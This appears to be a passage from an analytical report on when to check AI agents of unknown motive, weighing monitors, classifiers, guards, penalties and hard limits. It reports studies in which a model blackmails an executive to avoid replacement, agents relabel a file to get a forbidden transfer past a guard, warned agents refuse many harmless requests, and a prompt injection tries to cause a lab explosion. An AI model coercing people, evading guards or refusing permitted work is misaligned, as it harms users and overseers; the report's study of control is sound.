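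A direct test would measure *w*, the weight an agent gives to others, before and after a check is introduced. The agent repeatedly chooses whether to give up between 1 and 9 points so that a partner receives 10. If it gives up as many as 4 but refuses at 5, its *w* is between 0.4 and 0.5. Between these choices, the agent does ordinary work, such as entering data. The experimenter then introduces a small fine for errors in the data and measures the helping choices again. The fine does not change how many points the agent must give up to help, so an agent whose motives are unaffected will still give up as many as 4. If it stops at 2, the fine has crowded out some of its concern for the partner.

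Several comparison groups would be needed to interpret such a drop:

- A group whose prompt gains a passage of the same length about data quality, without a fine, shows whether any extra text has the same effect.
- A group that learns that a random draw imposed the fine shows whether agents read a check as news about how others behave, as in Sliwka's model.
- A group with a large fine shows whether weak checks do the most harm.
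- A group whose fine ends halfway through the session shows whether the effect outlasts the check, as it did for Falkinger's players.

The test should start with models that help without any check, such as Claude Fable 5 in Malenfant's scripted game, because a model that never helps cannot help less. Detecting a fall in helping from 60 to 50 percent of choices, at the usual significance level and power, takes about 390 independent runs per group, which is a small experiment with agents but would be a large one with people. Since all those runs sample one model, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with models from several developers.

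An agent that starts each session without memory of the last cannot carry over a changed attitude unless it has notes about the fine. The lasting effects that concern Frey and Bowles would have to come through training. To look for them, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalise detected breaches in only one, and then compare how much each copy helps when nobody is checking. Any difference would carry over to every agent running on the penalised model, including those whose operators never impose a fine.

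## What it costs to check agents that would have cooperated

A check has drawbacks even if it doesn't change any agent's motives. Somebody has to run it, and the agents have to wait for the result. Sometimes it stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong. It also takes decisions away from agents that may know more than the rule-maker, and it gives power to whoever operates it. For AI agents, researchers have measured the running cost, the delay and the wrongful blocks, but they know much less about the lost decisions and the operator's power.

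### Running a check and waiting for it

An AI agent's monitor is often another language model, which reads each action and decides whether to allow it. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor that reasoned in writing before deciding took 33 seconds per decision, while the agents took between 6 and 30 seconds per turn. The monitor used at least four to eight times as much computation as the agent's turn, and 41 to 64 times as much for agents that use only part of the model for each word. Reading the agent's internal activity instead took less than a tenth of a second, but it requires access to the model's inner workings.

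Operators can save money by checking fewer actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's programming agent, Claude Code, does this. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. Its first stage outputs one word, and only the actions flagged there go to a slower second stage that writes out its reasoning.

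Human reviewers run out of attention. Claude Code used to ask its users to approve commands one by one, and they approved 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic then gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while a classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, approving harmless requests seems to make reviewers more likely to miss a dangerous one.

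A tiresome check also tempts people to switch it off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Agents that check one another can waste effort too. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents try to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent knew one part and could pay a coin to work out another itself rather than rely on a teammate. A wrong password killed the agent that gave it, but if nobody gave a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. When a teammate was always right, four of the six models tested cut their checking by about 60 to 85 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash still checked almost six times a game. It did worst in every scenario in which the teammate sometimes failed, and 99 percent of its deaths were random eliminations after nobody gave a password. The ranking depends on Chen's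 rules, which penalize waiting.

A check is only worthwhile if its result could change a decision. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, evaluated seven models on this in 324 scenarios with imperfect partners, where the prompt stated the rules and costs and the best choice could be calculated. In 32 of the scenarios, testing a partner at the start cost more than it was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at every stage in 97 percent of all scenarios. An operator who has one agent supervise others may therefore get far more checking than the work needs, depending on the model.

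### Honest agents that a check stops

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about 17 times under the first stage alone and less than once, on average, under both. But adding the second stage also let more harmful actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the two stages together missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

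Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, most of its blocks may fall on agents that were doing nothing wrong. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Anthropic limits the harm from each error by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try another way. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that operators count wrongful blocks separately from justified ones, since only wrongful blocks are faults in the check.

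Making agents suspicious of one another can cost much more. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents. An attacker sent one agent a message meant to make the laboratory cause an explosion, and the agents could pass the instruction on. Some agents had a warning in their prompt, and others had a false memory of having refused a different malicious request. In a separate test, agents received requests that were odd but harmless. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models:

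| Defence | Simulations without an explosion (%) | Odd but harmless requests accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Warning to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Warning, with an order to resist actively | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The newest version of GPT-4o tested reacted most strongly. When ordered to resist actively, it never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7 percent of the harmless requests, down from 91.7 percent.

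If one odd request in 100 is an attack, the plain warning makes agents refuse roughly 330 harmless requests for every explosion it prevents. That is worthwhile to prevent an explosion, but not to prevent a spoiled spreadsheet. The false memories gave similar protection with no measurable loss of cooperation, so the loss depends on how an operator puts agents on their guard. Peigné and colleagues used models from 2024 and simple attacks, and willingness to accept odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

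### Decisions taken out of an agent's hands

People hand work to agents partly so that they don't have to make every decision themselves. The newsletter Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* gives the example of a household agent that buys electricity overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heating. Its owners often cannot say in advance exactly what they want and find out by seeing what the agent does. If they have to approve each step, they lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

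Claude Code's classifier treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. This stops an agent asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program) from deleting ones the user wanted to keep. It may also stop initiative that an employer would praise.

Nobody seems to have measured directly how much AI agents would add with more discretion. The nearest figure is Anthropic's finding that, among its business customers, people who use the automatic check submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) than those who don't. But those people chose the automatic check, so they may have been more productive anyway. The figure also compares two kinds of check and doesn't cover working with no check. Herz and Zihlmann's check on human online workers reduced their output by 5.5 percent.

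### The power of whoever runs the check

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argue that positions of power tend to go to those who most want to use them. They compare this to a state auctioning off a monopoly, where one of the highest bidders would be the person who meant to exploit it most. An AI monitor does not compete for its role, but the company or official that controls it may have competed hard for that control.

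*Are Two Knaves Better than One?* credits Hume with a consistent answer, which is to assume that the checker is also a knave and have the knaves check each other. This works only if their interests differ, and the classifier that Anthropic described was itself a Claude model. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something, but this does not address blind spots they share. A single classifier also repeats any misjudgement in every session. Users can change many of the classifier's rules or turn it off, which limits the power it gives Anthropic over them, but the agents cannot do either.

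### Whether suspicion creates knaves

Two experiments on AI models come close to testing Frey's warning about rules written for knaves, though neither imposed an actual check.

Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, gave four models the role of an email assistant that learns that its company plans to replace it and that the chief executive is having an affair. Some prompts added that colleagues trusted the assistant, and others that colleagues doubted its reliability and would soon review its performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail or other coercion in 41.5 percent of trials with a neutral prompt, 19 percent with the trusting one and 37.5 percent with the distrustful one. The other three models rarely did so under any prompt. Distrust made no clear difference, while the trusting prompt reduced coercion in Gemini. That prompt also told the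 model that nobody was testing it, which may account for part of the effect.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the text from which models first learn. They trained several small models from scratch on the same web text and added about 1 percent of artificial documents to some of them. In these documents, AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly. The models then answered thousands of questions that offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving a developer to avoid being shut down. Some of the questions covered situations that the added documents had described, and the rest did not:

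| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents (%) | Misaligned choices, other situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not extend to other situations. After further training in following instructions, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger, lasting effect. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them still made misaligned choices only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

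The study by Tice and colleagues is weak support for the idea that treating agents as knaves makes them knaves. Its models were trained on stories about AI, and nobody fined, blocked or monitored them. A rulebook written on Hume's maxim might enter the training text of later models, but it would be a tiny part of that text, whereas Tice and colleagues added nearly 15 million documents. The strongest evidence of harm is that models improved when the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the training text, which suggests that what people ordinarily write about AI does affect models. But the models were small, were tested only on questions with two possible answers, and did not go through all the training that commercial models receive.

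The result has a more practical use for rule-makers. Many of the helpful documents showed an AI system considering the bad action and explaining why it chose the other one. Rule-makers can likewise describe a temptation openly, and even penalise agents that give in to it, while also describing agents that resist.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how these costs combine. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Harm is the shortfall from what an unchecked knight would produce, and for each agent:

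- *p* is the chance that it is a knave.
- *H* is the harm a knave does unchecked, and *h* the harm it does if checked.
- *c* is the cost of running the check.
- *k* is the value a knight no longer adds once it is checked, because it waits, gets blocked or loses discretion.
- *q* is the share of knights that the check turns into knaves.

The expected costs per agent are

trusting: *p* × *H*

checking: *c* + [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*] × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *k*.

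Under a check, every agent costs *c*. Those that were knaves already and those that the check has turned into knaves each do harm *h*, and the remaining knights each add *k* less than before. Let *m* = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *k*, the average loss on an agent that began as a knight. Checking is then cheaper than trusting if

*p* > (*c* + *m*) / (*H* − *h* + *m*).

Suppose that *H* is 1,000, *h* is 100 and *c* is 10. The check pays for itself if the chance that an agent is a knave exceeds:

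| | No knights turn into knaves (*q* = 0) | One knight in five does (*q* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked knights add as much as before (*k* = 0) | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Checked knights add 40 less (*k* = 40) | 5.3% | 6.5% |

A rule-maker who counts only the cost of the check itself would therefore start checking when the share of knaves is about a sixth of the level that justifies checking when the other costs are present. At *p* = 1 percent, trusting costs 10 per agent, while checking costs 11 at best and about 62 at worst.

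The effect of *q* depends on how much harm a checked knave can still do. If *k* is zero, the thresholds are:

| Harm by a checked knave (*h*) | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.4% | 9.2% |

If a check stops all harm, a knight turned knave can do no damage. Le Grand attached this condition to the defence of performance pay. A check that stops only some of the harm creates knaves and then lets them do damage. In the figures from Claude Code, stopping 89 percent of the harm leaves an *h* of 110, much as in the example, while a reviewer who stops 13.6 percent leaves an *h* of 864. If that review also turned one knight in five into a knave, it would be worthwhile only when at least 59 percent of the agents were knaves to begin with.

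Nobody has yet measured *q* for AI agents. For deciding whether to check, *p* should be the chance that an agent does serious harm for any reason, which may be far higher than the chance that it is a knave, because a knight can do harm too. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, someone hijacks it with planted instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice. If *p* were 21 percent, the rate at which Mythos 5 overstepped in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, checking would be worthwhile in all four cases of the first table.

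### Ten knaves or a thousand

The calculation treats each agent separately. In a population of 1,000 agents whose characters are independent, a *p* of 1 percent means about ten knaves. If nobody checks them, they do about 10,000 in harm, and more than 20 knaves would turn up less than once in 500 such populations. If the 1,000 agents are copies of one model with a shared disposition, there is a 99 percent chance of no knaves at all and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. The average harm is still 10,000, but the worst case is now 1,000,000. For the copies, the total costs are:

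| | All are knights (99%) | All are knaves (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Check, *k* = 0 and *q* = 0 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 11,000 |
| Check, *k* = 40 and *q* = 0.2 | 62,000 | 110,000 | 62,480 |

Trusting is cheaper on average in both cases. But an operator that could not survive a loss of 1,000,000 might sensibly pay 1,000 more on average to reduce the worst loss to 110,000. Paying 52,000 more for the same protection is much harder to justify. The operator has little reason to pay extra when the agents are independent, because the loss hardly varies.

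Using several models makes a population of agents more diverse only if the agents stay different. *The Interaction Tax* reports that agents running on different models reached a consensus immediately when they read each other's work. On open-ended tasks, the first exchange made their solutions worse 57 percent of the time. The finding concerns solutions, not motives, but agents that settle on one answer so quickly might also settle on a shortcut.

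### Brennan and Buchanan on designing for the worst case

Brennan and Buchanan defend Hume's maxim without claiming that most people are knaves. They compare a constitution to a building contract. Someone hiring a builder will choose one with a good reputation, then have a lawyer draft the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists for that possibility. Brennan and Buchanan add that whether to have a formal contract at all depends on its cost. The analogy makes this cost look small because an honest builder loses little by signing, so *k* and *q* in the notation above are close to zero. They may not be close to zero for a surgeon or an AI agent that works under the rules every day.

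Brennan and Buchanan mainly argue that people who are worse than average do more harm than better people do good. With monopolies, for example, the loss to society grows with the square of the distance between the monopolist's output and the competitive level. Suppose half of all monopolists exploit their position fully, each causing a loss of 1, and half behave as if they had competitors and cause none. The average loss is 0.5, but an analyst who imagined one typical monopolist, halfway between the two, would put it at 0.25. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that a designer should assume people are somewhat worse than average.

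The argument is sound, but it justifies moving only part of the way towards the worst case. To get the right loss of 0.5 from a single imaginary monopolist, the analyst must place it 71 percent of the way to full exploitation (the square root of 0.5). If only one monopolist in 100 exploits its position, the right figure is 10 percent, and assuming that all of them do would overstate the loss a hundredfold. A designer can also avoid the error by keeping knights and knaves separate, as the break-even calculation does. That calculation already includes the full harm of every knave, and trusting still gives a smaller expected loss than checking when knaves are rare enough.

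Brennan and Buchanan recognise that strict rules have drawbacks. A constitutional ban on budget deficits, for example, would restrain irresponsible politicians but might also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy. They accept that whether such a rule does more good than harm depends on how public-spirited politicians are.

Their argument is stronger for copies of one model. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of knaves, because knaves can help one another and fewer honest agents are left to stop them. If ten knaves do 10,000 in harm, then 1,000 do 100 million. The average harm from the copies is then 1 million, about 90 times that from independent agents, so even an operator that cares only about averages should check the copies.

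Some harms need only one knave. If a single knave can leak a secret and further knaves add no damage, 1,000 independent agents will almost certainly leak it, while the copies have a 99 percent chance of keeping it. An operator therefore has to know which kind of harm it fears before it can say which population needs stricter rules.

Brennan and Buchanan's other reason comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that honest people must guard against everybody because they cannot tell who is wicked. In their example, a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains one dollar by defecting against a partner who cooperates and 20 dollars by defecting against one who defects. Players who value a partner's dollar at ten cents will cooperate only if they expect about 90 percent of partners to cooperate, so a small share of knaves can make everyone defect.

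The break-even calculation assumes that knights stay knights if nobody checks the knaves. If instead 2 percent of knights turn into knaves when there is no check, the break-even share of knaves falls from 6.5 to 4.5 percent in the case least favorable to checking (*k* = 40, *q* = 0.2).

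## Building rules for agents of unknown motive

A rule-maker can use the break-even calculation to decide whether to check agents, but checks are only one kind of rule. Four devices, which require very different things of an agent, suit a rule-maker who doesn't know the agents' motives: rewards that make the same act best for both knights and knaves, selection of agents before work starts, penalties that rise with each breach, and hard limits on a few dangerous acts.

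### One act that suits both motives

Under a rule of this kind, such as Le Grand's grants for doctors' premises, a knight does the useful thing to help others and a knave does it for the reward, so nobody has to find out which kind an agent is. But the rule works only if the rule-maker knows which act is best and the agent wants what the rule offers.

AI agents may not want a reward. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that ordinary incentives depend on self-interest, which AI agents may lack, since by default they value neither money nor freedom. A developer could train an agent to care about its own funds, but the agent would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. An agent that valued its freedom might resist a shutdown. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they lack competence, as when a customer service agent misstates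 company policy in an unfamiliar case. Rewarding the agent would not directly correct this, but rewarding the operator might help, because the operator chooses the model and writes its instructions.

### Choosing agents before sanctioning them

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed in 1996 that institutions should be designed first for people willing to comply, and only then for knaves. In *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, Tena-Sánchez (2011) has the designer first screen agents and options, then add sanctions that do not insult the people subject to them, and reserve harsh sanctions for those who repeatedly behave as knaves.

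Courts use screening when they let either side reject a juror who has a stake in the case. This doesn't require accusing the juror of dishonesty, or using surveillance or penalties to keep them impartial. Designers can screen options as well as people, by adding a useful option, such as a way to complain, or by removing a tempting one so that a knave never faces it. A knight loses little from either change.

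Pettit puts screening first because people who comply often don't consider breaking the rule at all. In Tena-Sánchez's example, a library reader who feels a sudden urge to steal a book does not work out the odds of getting caught. A prominent penalty can lead readers to weigh theft as an option. Harsh penalties may also deter conscientious people from taking a job, while very high rewards attract people who come for the money.

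Economists distinguish between an agent's hidden type, meaning what it is like, and its hidden action, meaning what it does unobserved. Screening deals with type and monitoring with action. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this distinction to systems in which one AI agent hands out work to others. The supervisor faces both problems because it cannot see everything the others have read and may see little of their reasoning.

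Screening for character works only if tests reveal an agent's character and that character stays the same afterwards. An operator can run a model through thousands of tests at little expense, but the model may recognise them and behave differently, and the results apply only to the version and instructions tested. Screening for conflicts of interest avoids both problems. To keep an agent from judging its own firm's work, a rule-maker needs only a reliable record of who operates it.

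### Penalties that rise with repeated breaches

In 1992, the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves to a harsher step only when the milder one has failed, and keeps drastic measures, such as withdrawing a company's licence, as a last resort. If the offender starts to comply, the regulator returns to milder measures. A knight who makes a mistake therefore gets an explanation, while a persistent knave faces steadily worse consequences. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar practice in communities that had shared pastures or irrigation systems for generations, where a first offence brought only a small penalty.

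Having a drastic measure available makes the milder ones credible, so the regulator should rarely have to use it. According to Tena-Sánchez, a single harsh penalty works less well than a ladder of increasingly severe measures, partly because officials are reluctant to impose it for a small offence. Paying agents to improve fits badly in the middle of the ladder, because an agent could break the rules to qualify for the money.

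Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, who studied environmental policy, wanted the move from one step to the next to be nearly automatic, so that powerful companies could not lobby their way out of it. They also identified two situations in which the pyramid works badly. When a breach would cause irreversible and catastrophic loss, the regulator should apply several measures at once instead of waiting for each to fail. When a trade has many small firms that the regulator rarely meets, the regulator can hold a large company responsible for its small suppliers.

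An AI agent is like one of those small firms, because its next session may start under another name and with no memory of a warning. The operator can take the role of the large company.

### Hard limits on a few acts

A rule-maker can also make a breach impossible, which works even on an agent that has nothing to lose.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary office building on a hot afternoon. The electricity grid offers to pay for a cut of 120 kilowatts, and the agent that operates the building proposes to let the cooling water warm by three degrees. A separate program, the verifier, predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. The worst case of 28.5 exceeds a fixed ceiling of 28, so the verifier rejects the proposal and gives its reasons. The agent then proposes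 a two-degree rise with some cooling beforehand. The worst case is now 27.9, and the verifier accepts. The exchange takes 47 seconds.

In Ghoroghi's view, the ceiling should be a hard limit because the harm is immediate, falls on people who have no part in the negotiation, and can be predicted in time. The building's carbon budget does not meet these conditions, because one afternoon uses little of it and the forecast is uncertain. The owner therefore audits it later and penalises persistent overruns.

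A hard limit treats knights and knaves alike, so a wrongly refused knight loses as much as a rightly refused knave. Ghoroghi would therefore let agents revise a refused proposal or appeal to a person, and would compensate them for the verifier's errors. Each limit also blocks some useful acts with the harmful ones, which is a reason to have few limits.

### What the devices need from an agent

| Device | Memory | Lasting identity | Something to gain or lose |
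|---|---|---|---|
| One act that suits both motives | No | No | Yes |
| Screening for character | No | Yes | No |
| Screening for conflicts of interest | No | Only the operator's | No |
| Rising penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard limits | No | No | No |

An AI agent has each of the three only in part, because its operator decides what notes it keeps, which model and instructions it runs on, and what goal it pursues.

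The operator usually has all three. A company keeps records, needs a stable name to hold contracts, and can lose money. Rising penalties therefore make most sense for operators, provided that an excluded company cannot return under a new name. An established company could vouch for each newcomer and share any penalties the newcomer incurs. Penalties on operators also have limited reach, because a company that rents a model can rewrite its instructions or switch to another model, but only the developer can retrain it.

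### Proposals and the motives they assume

Törnberg expects free-riding and leaves open what the agents themselves want. The proposal has seven principles:

- Those who benefit from a shared resource contribute to it.
- Authority is accountable and open to challenge.
- Separate bodies handle tasks that need different standards, such as judging whether a finding is sound and whether it matters.
- Reviewers form their judgments independently.
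- The institution rewards criticism and correction.
- People set the goals, and agents choose the methods.
- The institution revises its rules in the light of experience.

Törnberg has built a scientific journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, on five of these. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers, so a knave that wants to publish has to review, as a knight might have done anyway. The scheme depends heavily on how well the journal can tell whether a review is adequate. Suppose a careful review costs an operator 3 and an empty one costs nothing. If the journal detects half of the empty reviews, a credit must be worth more than 6 for a careful review to be the better choice. Törnberg recognises the risk of superficial reviews and suggests that the journal review the reviews.

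Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, compares rules that rely on an agent's disposition with rules that do not. An agent holds a confidential file and needs a specialist. An outside specialist is worth 10 points and one inside the organisation between 2 and 10, but the file may not leave without approval. Asking for approval still yields 9. Some agents had only a written rule. Others worked under a guard, a program that blocks forbidden transfers. Each set of rules governed 384 runs:

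| Rules | Forbidden transfers | Tasks completed without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5 |
| Guard that trusts the file's current label | 22 | 93.2 |
| Guard that trusts the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6 |

The detailed written rule and the better guard both reduced forbidden transfers to zero, but for different reasons. Under the written rule, no agent attempted one. Under the better guard, agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 runs, and the guard stopped them all. In 44 of those runs the agent still finished the task properly, because the guard let it try another way. The written rule worked because these agents were willing to follow it, so it might fail with agents that are not. The guard would still work with such agents, as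 long as the record it checks is accurate. The weaker guard failed because some agents relabelled the file, and it then let the file through.

The task was simple and artificial. The agents under each guard learned which record that guard consulted, so the comparison is between whole sets of rules and cannot isolate the effect of software.

X also found that agents who know a limit can request the full amount even when they need less. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and software capped every request at 30. Among agents that aimed to maximise everyone's welfare and needed less than 30, 2 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the agents did not know the cap, and 16 were when they did. A sentence telling agents to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero.

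In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that an agent has unknown preferences but pursues them consistently. They ask whether people should limit what such an agent may do or reshape what it wants. In their model, the best action is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent learns and the human does not. The agent aims too high by an amount *b*, its bias. A weaker AI monitor can see *b* but cannot do the work, and it has its own bias, *w*. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the best one.

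The human decides how much power to give the monitor. It may only approve the agent or replace its action with a fixed 0.5, it may restrict the actions open to the agent, or it may set the agent's rewards. Suppose that *w* is 0.1, and that the agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and no bias otherwise. The human's expected losses are then

approval: 0.09 × *p*

limited permissions: 0.0027 + 0.0607 × *p*

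rewards: 0.01.

Approval is best if *p* is below about 9 percent, limited permissions between 9 and 12 percent, and rewards above that. A monitor that controls rewards makes the agent want what the monitor wants. This removes any bias the agent had but always imposes the monitor's, even on an unbiased agent. A monitor that can only approve leaves an unbiased agent alone.

Bergemann and colleagues also design a menu of rewards from which a biased monitor would still choose the right one. If the monitor misreports the agent's bias, the agent will sometimes take an extreme action, and the monitor's expected loss from that outweighs any gain. The scheme depends on the monitor foreseeing this and on the agent responding precisely to rewards. The experiments on stated incentives give little reason to expect such precision. The model fits better if the rewards are the ones developers use in training,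 which change the agent's preferences instead of appealing to those it already has.

These authors all reject the assumption that agents are public-spirited, but they differ in what they rely on instead. Törnberg relies on the operators' interests, while X's guard doesn't rely on any motive. Bergemann and colleagues rely on agents responding to rewards, as does the governance graph in *Institutional AI*.

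### Shared software maintained by several firms

Suppose five firms rely on the same software and each runs agents that maintain it. The agents comment on proposed changes, merge them into the common code, and release new versions to users. The project's managers, who write the rules, don't know what any firm's agents would do if nobody watched.

The break-even formula gives a threshold for each task. In the table, *H* is the harm a knave does unchecked, *h* the harm it does despite a check, *c* the cost of checking and *k* the value a check takes from a knight's work. The figures are invented, and *q* is zero, so no knight turns into a knave. The last column shows how many independent test runs without a harmful act are needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below the threshold.

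| Task | *H* | *h* | *c* | *k* | Check if *p* exceeds | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18% | 15 |
| Merging code | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 5.3% | 55 |
| Releasing to users | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.2% | about 1,480 |

Comments need no approval unless the agents are very bad. At a *p* of 1 percent, the loss from trusting an agent is 0.12, compared with about 2 from checking it. Instead of requiring approval, the managers can move an agent's firm up the queue for its own changes when tests confirm a fault that the agent pointed out in another firm's code. The place in the queue gives knaves a reason to report faults that knights would report to protect users, and empty comments earn nothing.

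This depends on comments being nearly harmless. Other agents read the comments, and a hostile comment could contain instructions to them. If agents obey such instructions, *H* is far more than 12, so the managers have to make sure that no agent treats a comment as an order.

For merging, the managers can combine screening with rising penalties. A firm's agents must complete the 55 test runs before they may merge, and no agent reviews a change from its own firm. Suppose the managers then believe that 2 percent of firms run dangerous agents, and that one in ten merges by those agents is faulty, compared with one in 50 by other agents. Since 2 percent is below the 5.3 percent threshold, agents merge without review.

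After one faulty merge, the probability that this firm's agents are dangerous rises from 2 to 9 percent. The managers explain the fault to the firm and begin to review its merges, a mild step that an honest firm has little reason to resent. Eight good merges in a row bring the probability back below 5.3 percent, and the reviews can stop. If the faults continue, the firm loses its right to merge for a month and eventually for good. A knave could behave well for exactly eight merges, so the managers should give less weight to a clean record under review and inspect some later merges at random.

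Releasing needs a hard limit. A faulty release harms users who had no say, and nobody can fully undo it, so a ladder of penalties would start too late. The threshold for releasing is also so low that the managers could hardly show that any agent meets it. The 384 clean runs under X's detailed rule are compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, which would be low enough for merging but not for releasing. Software should therefore refuse to publish a version unless a person and an agent from a second firm have approved it.

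The approval should apply to one exact version and be kept in a record that agents cannot edit. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one version and publish another, much as X's agents relabelled the file. If the software refuses, the agent should learn why and be able to submit a corrected version.

### If every firm runs the same model

If all the firms' agents are copies of one model, the firms still have separate interests, so rewards and penalties for firms still have some effect. But copies tend to miss the same faults, so the reward for comments would still bring in reports, but not of the faults the model misses. The managers could offer a larger reward for faults found by a different model or by a person.

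Reviews by another firm's agent also become less useful. An *h* of 100 for merging implies that the reviewer stops 90 percent of the harm. If the reviewer is a copy that shares the writer's errors and stops only 40 percent, *h* is 600 and the threshold rises from 5.3 to 11.4 percent. In many cases the review would then no longer be worth doing, and the managers would do better to use another model or more tests.

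For releases, suppose that two approvers each miss 10 percent of the harm. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1 percent, which gives the *h* of 1,000 in the table. If they are copies that miss the same things, *h* is 10,000. Checking is still worthwhile, but a knave does ten times as much harm as when the errors are independent. That is why one of the approvers should be a person. The managers can also limit *H* by sending each version to one user in 100 first. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a fault that shows up at that stage does 1,000 in harm instead of 100,000.

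If one firm's agent merges dangerous code because of a flaw in the model all five firms use, excluding that firm as a penalty leaves four others with the same flaw. The managers should instead start reviewing all five firms' merges at once, unless the fault came from that firm's own instructions. Good merges from all five then count towards ending the reviews, so the project may return to normal sooner.

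Screening takes less work, because one set of tests covers every firm, but a new version of the model makes all the results out of date at once. The managers can require the firms to upgrade one at a time. While the first firm tries the new version, agents at the other four still run the old one and can review the first firm's merges.
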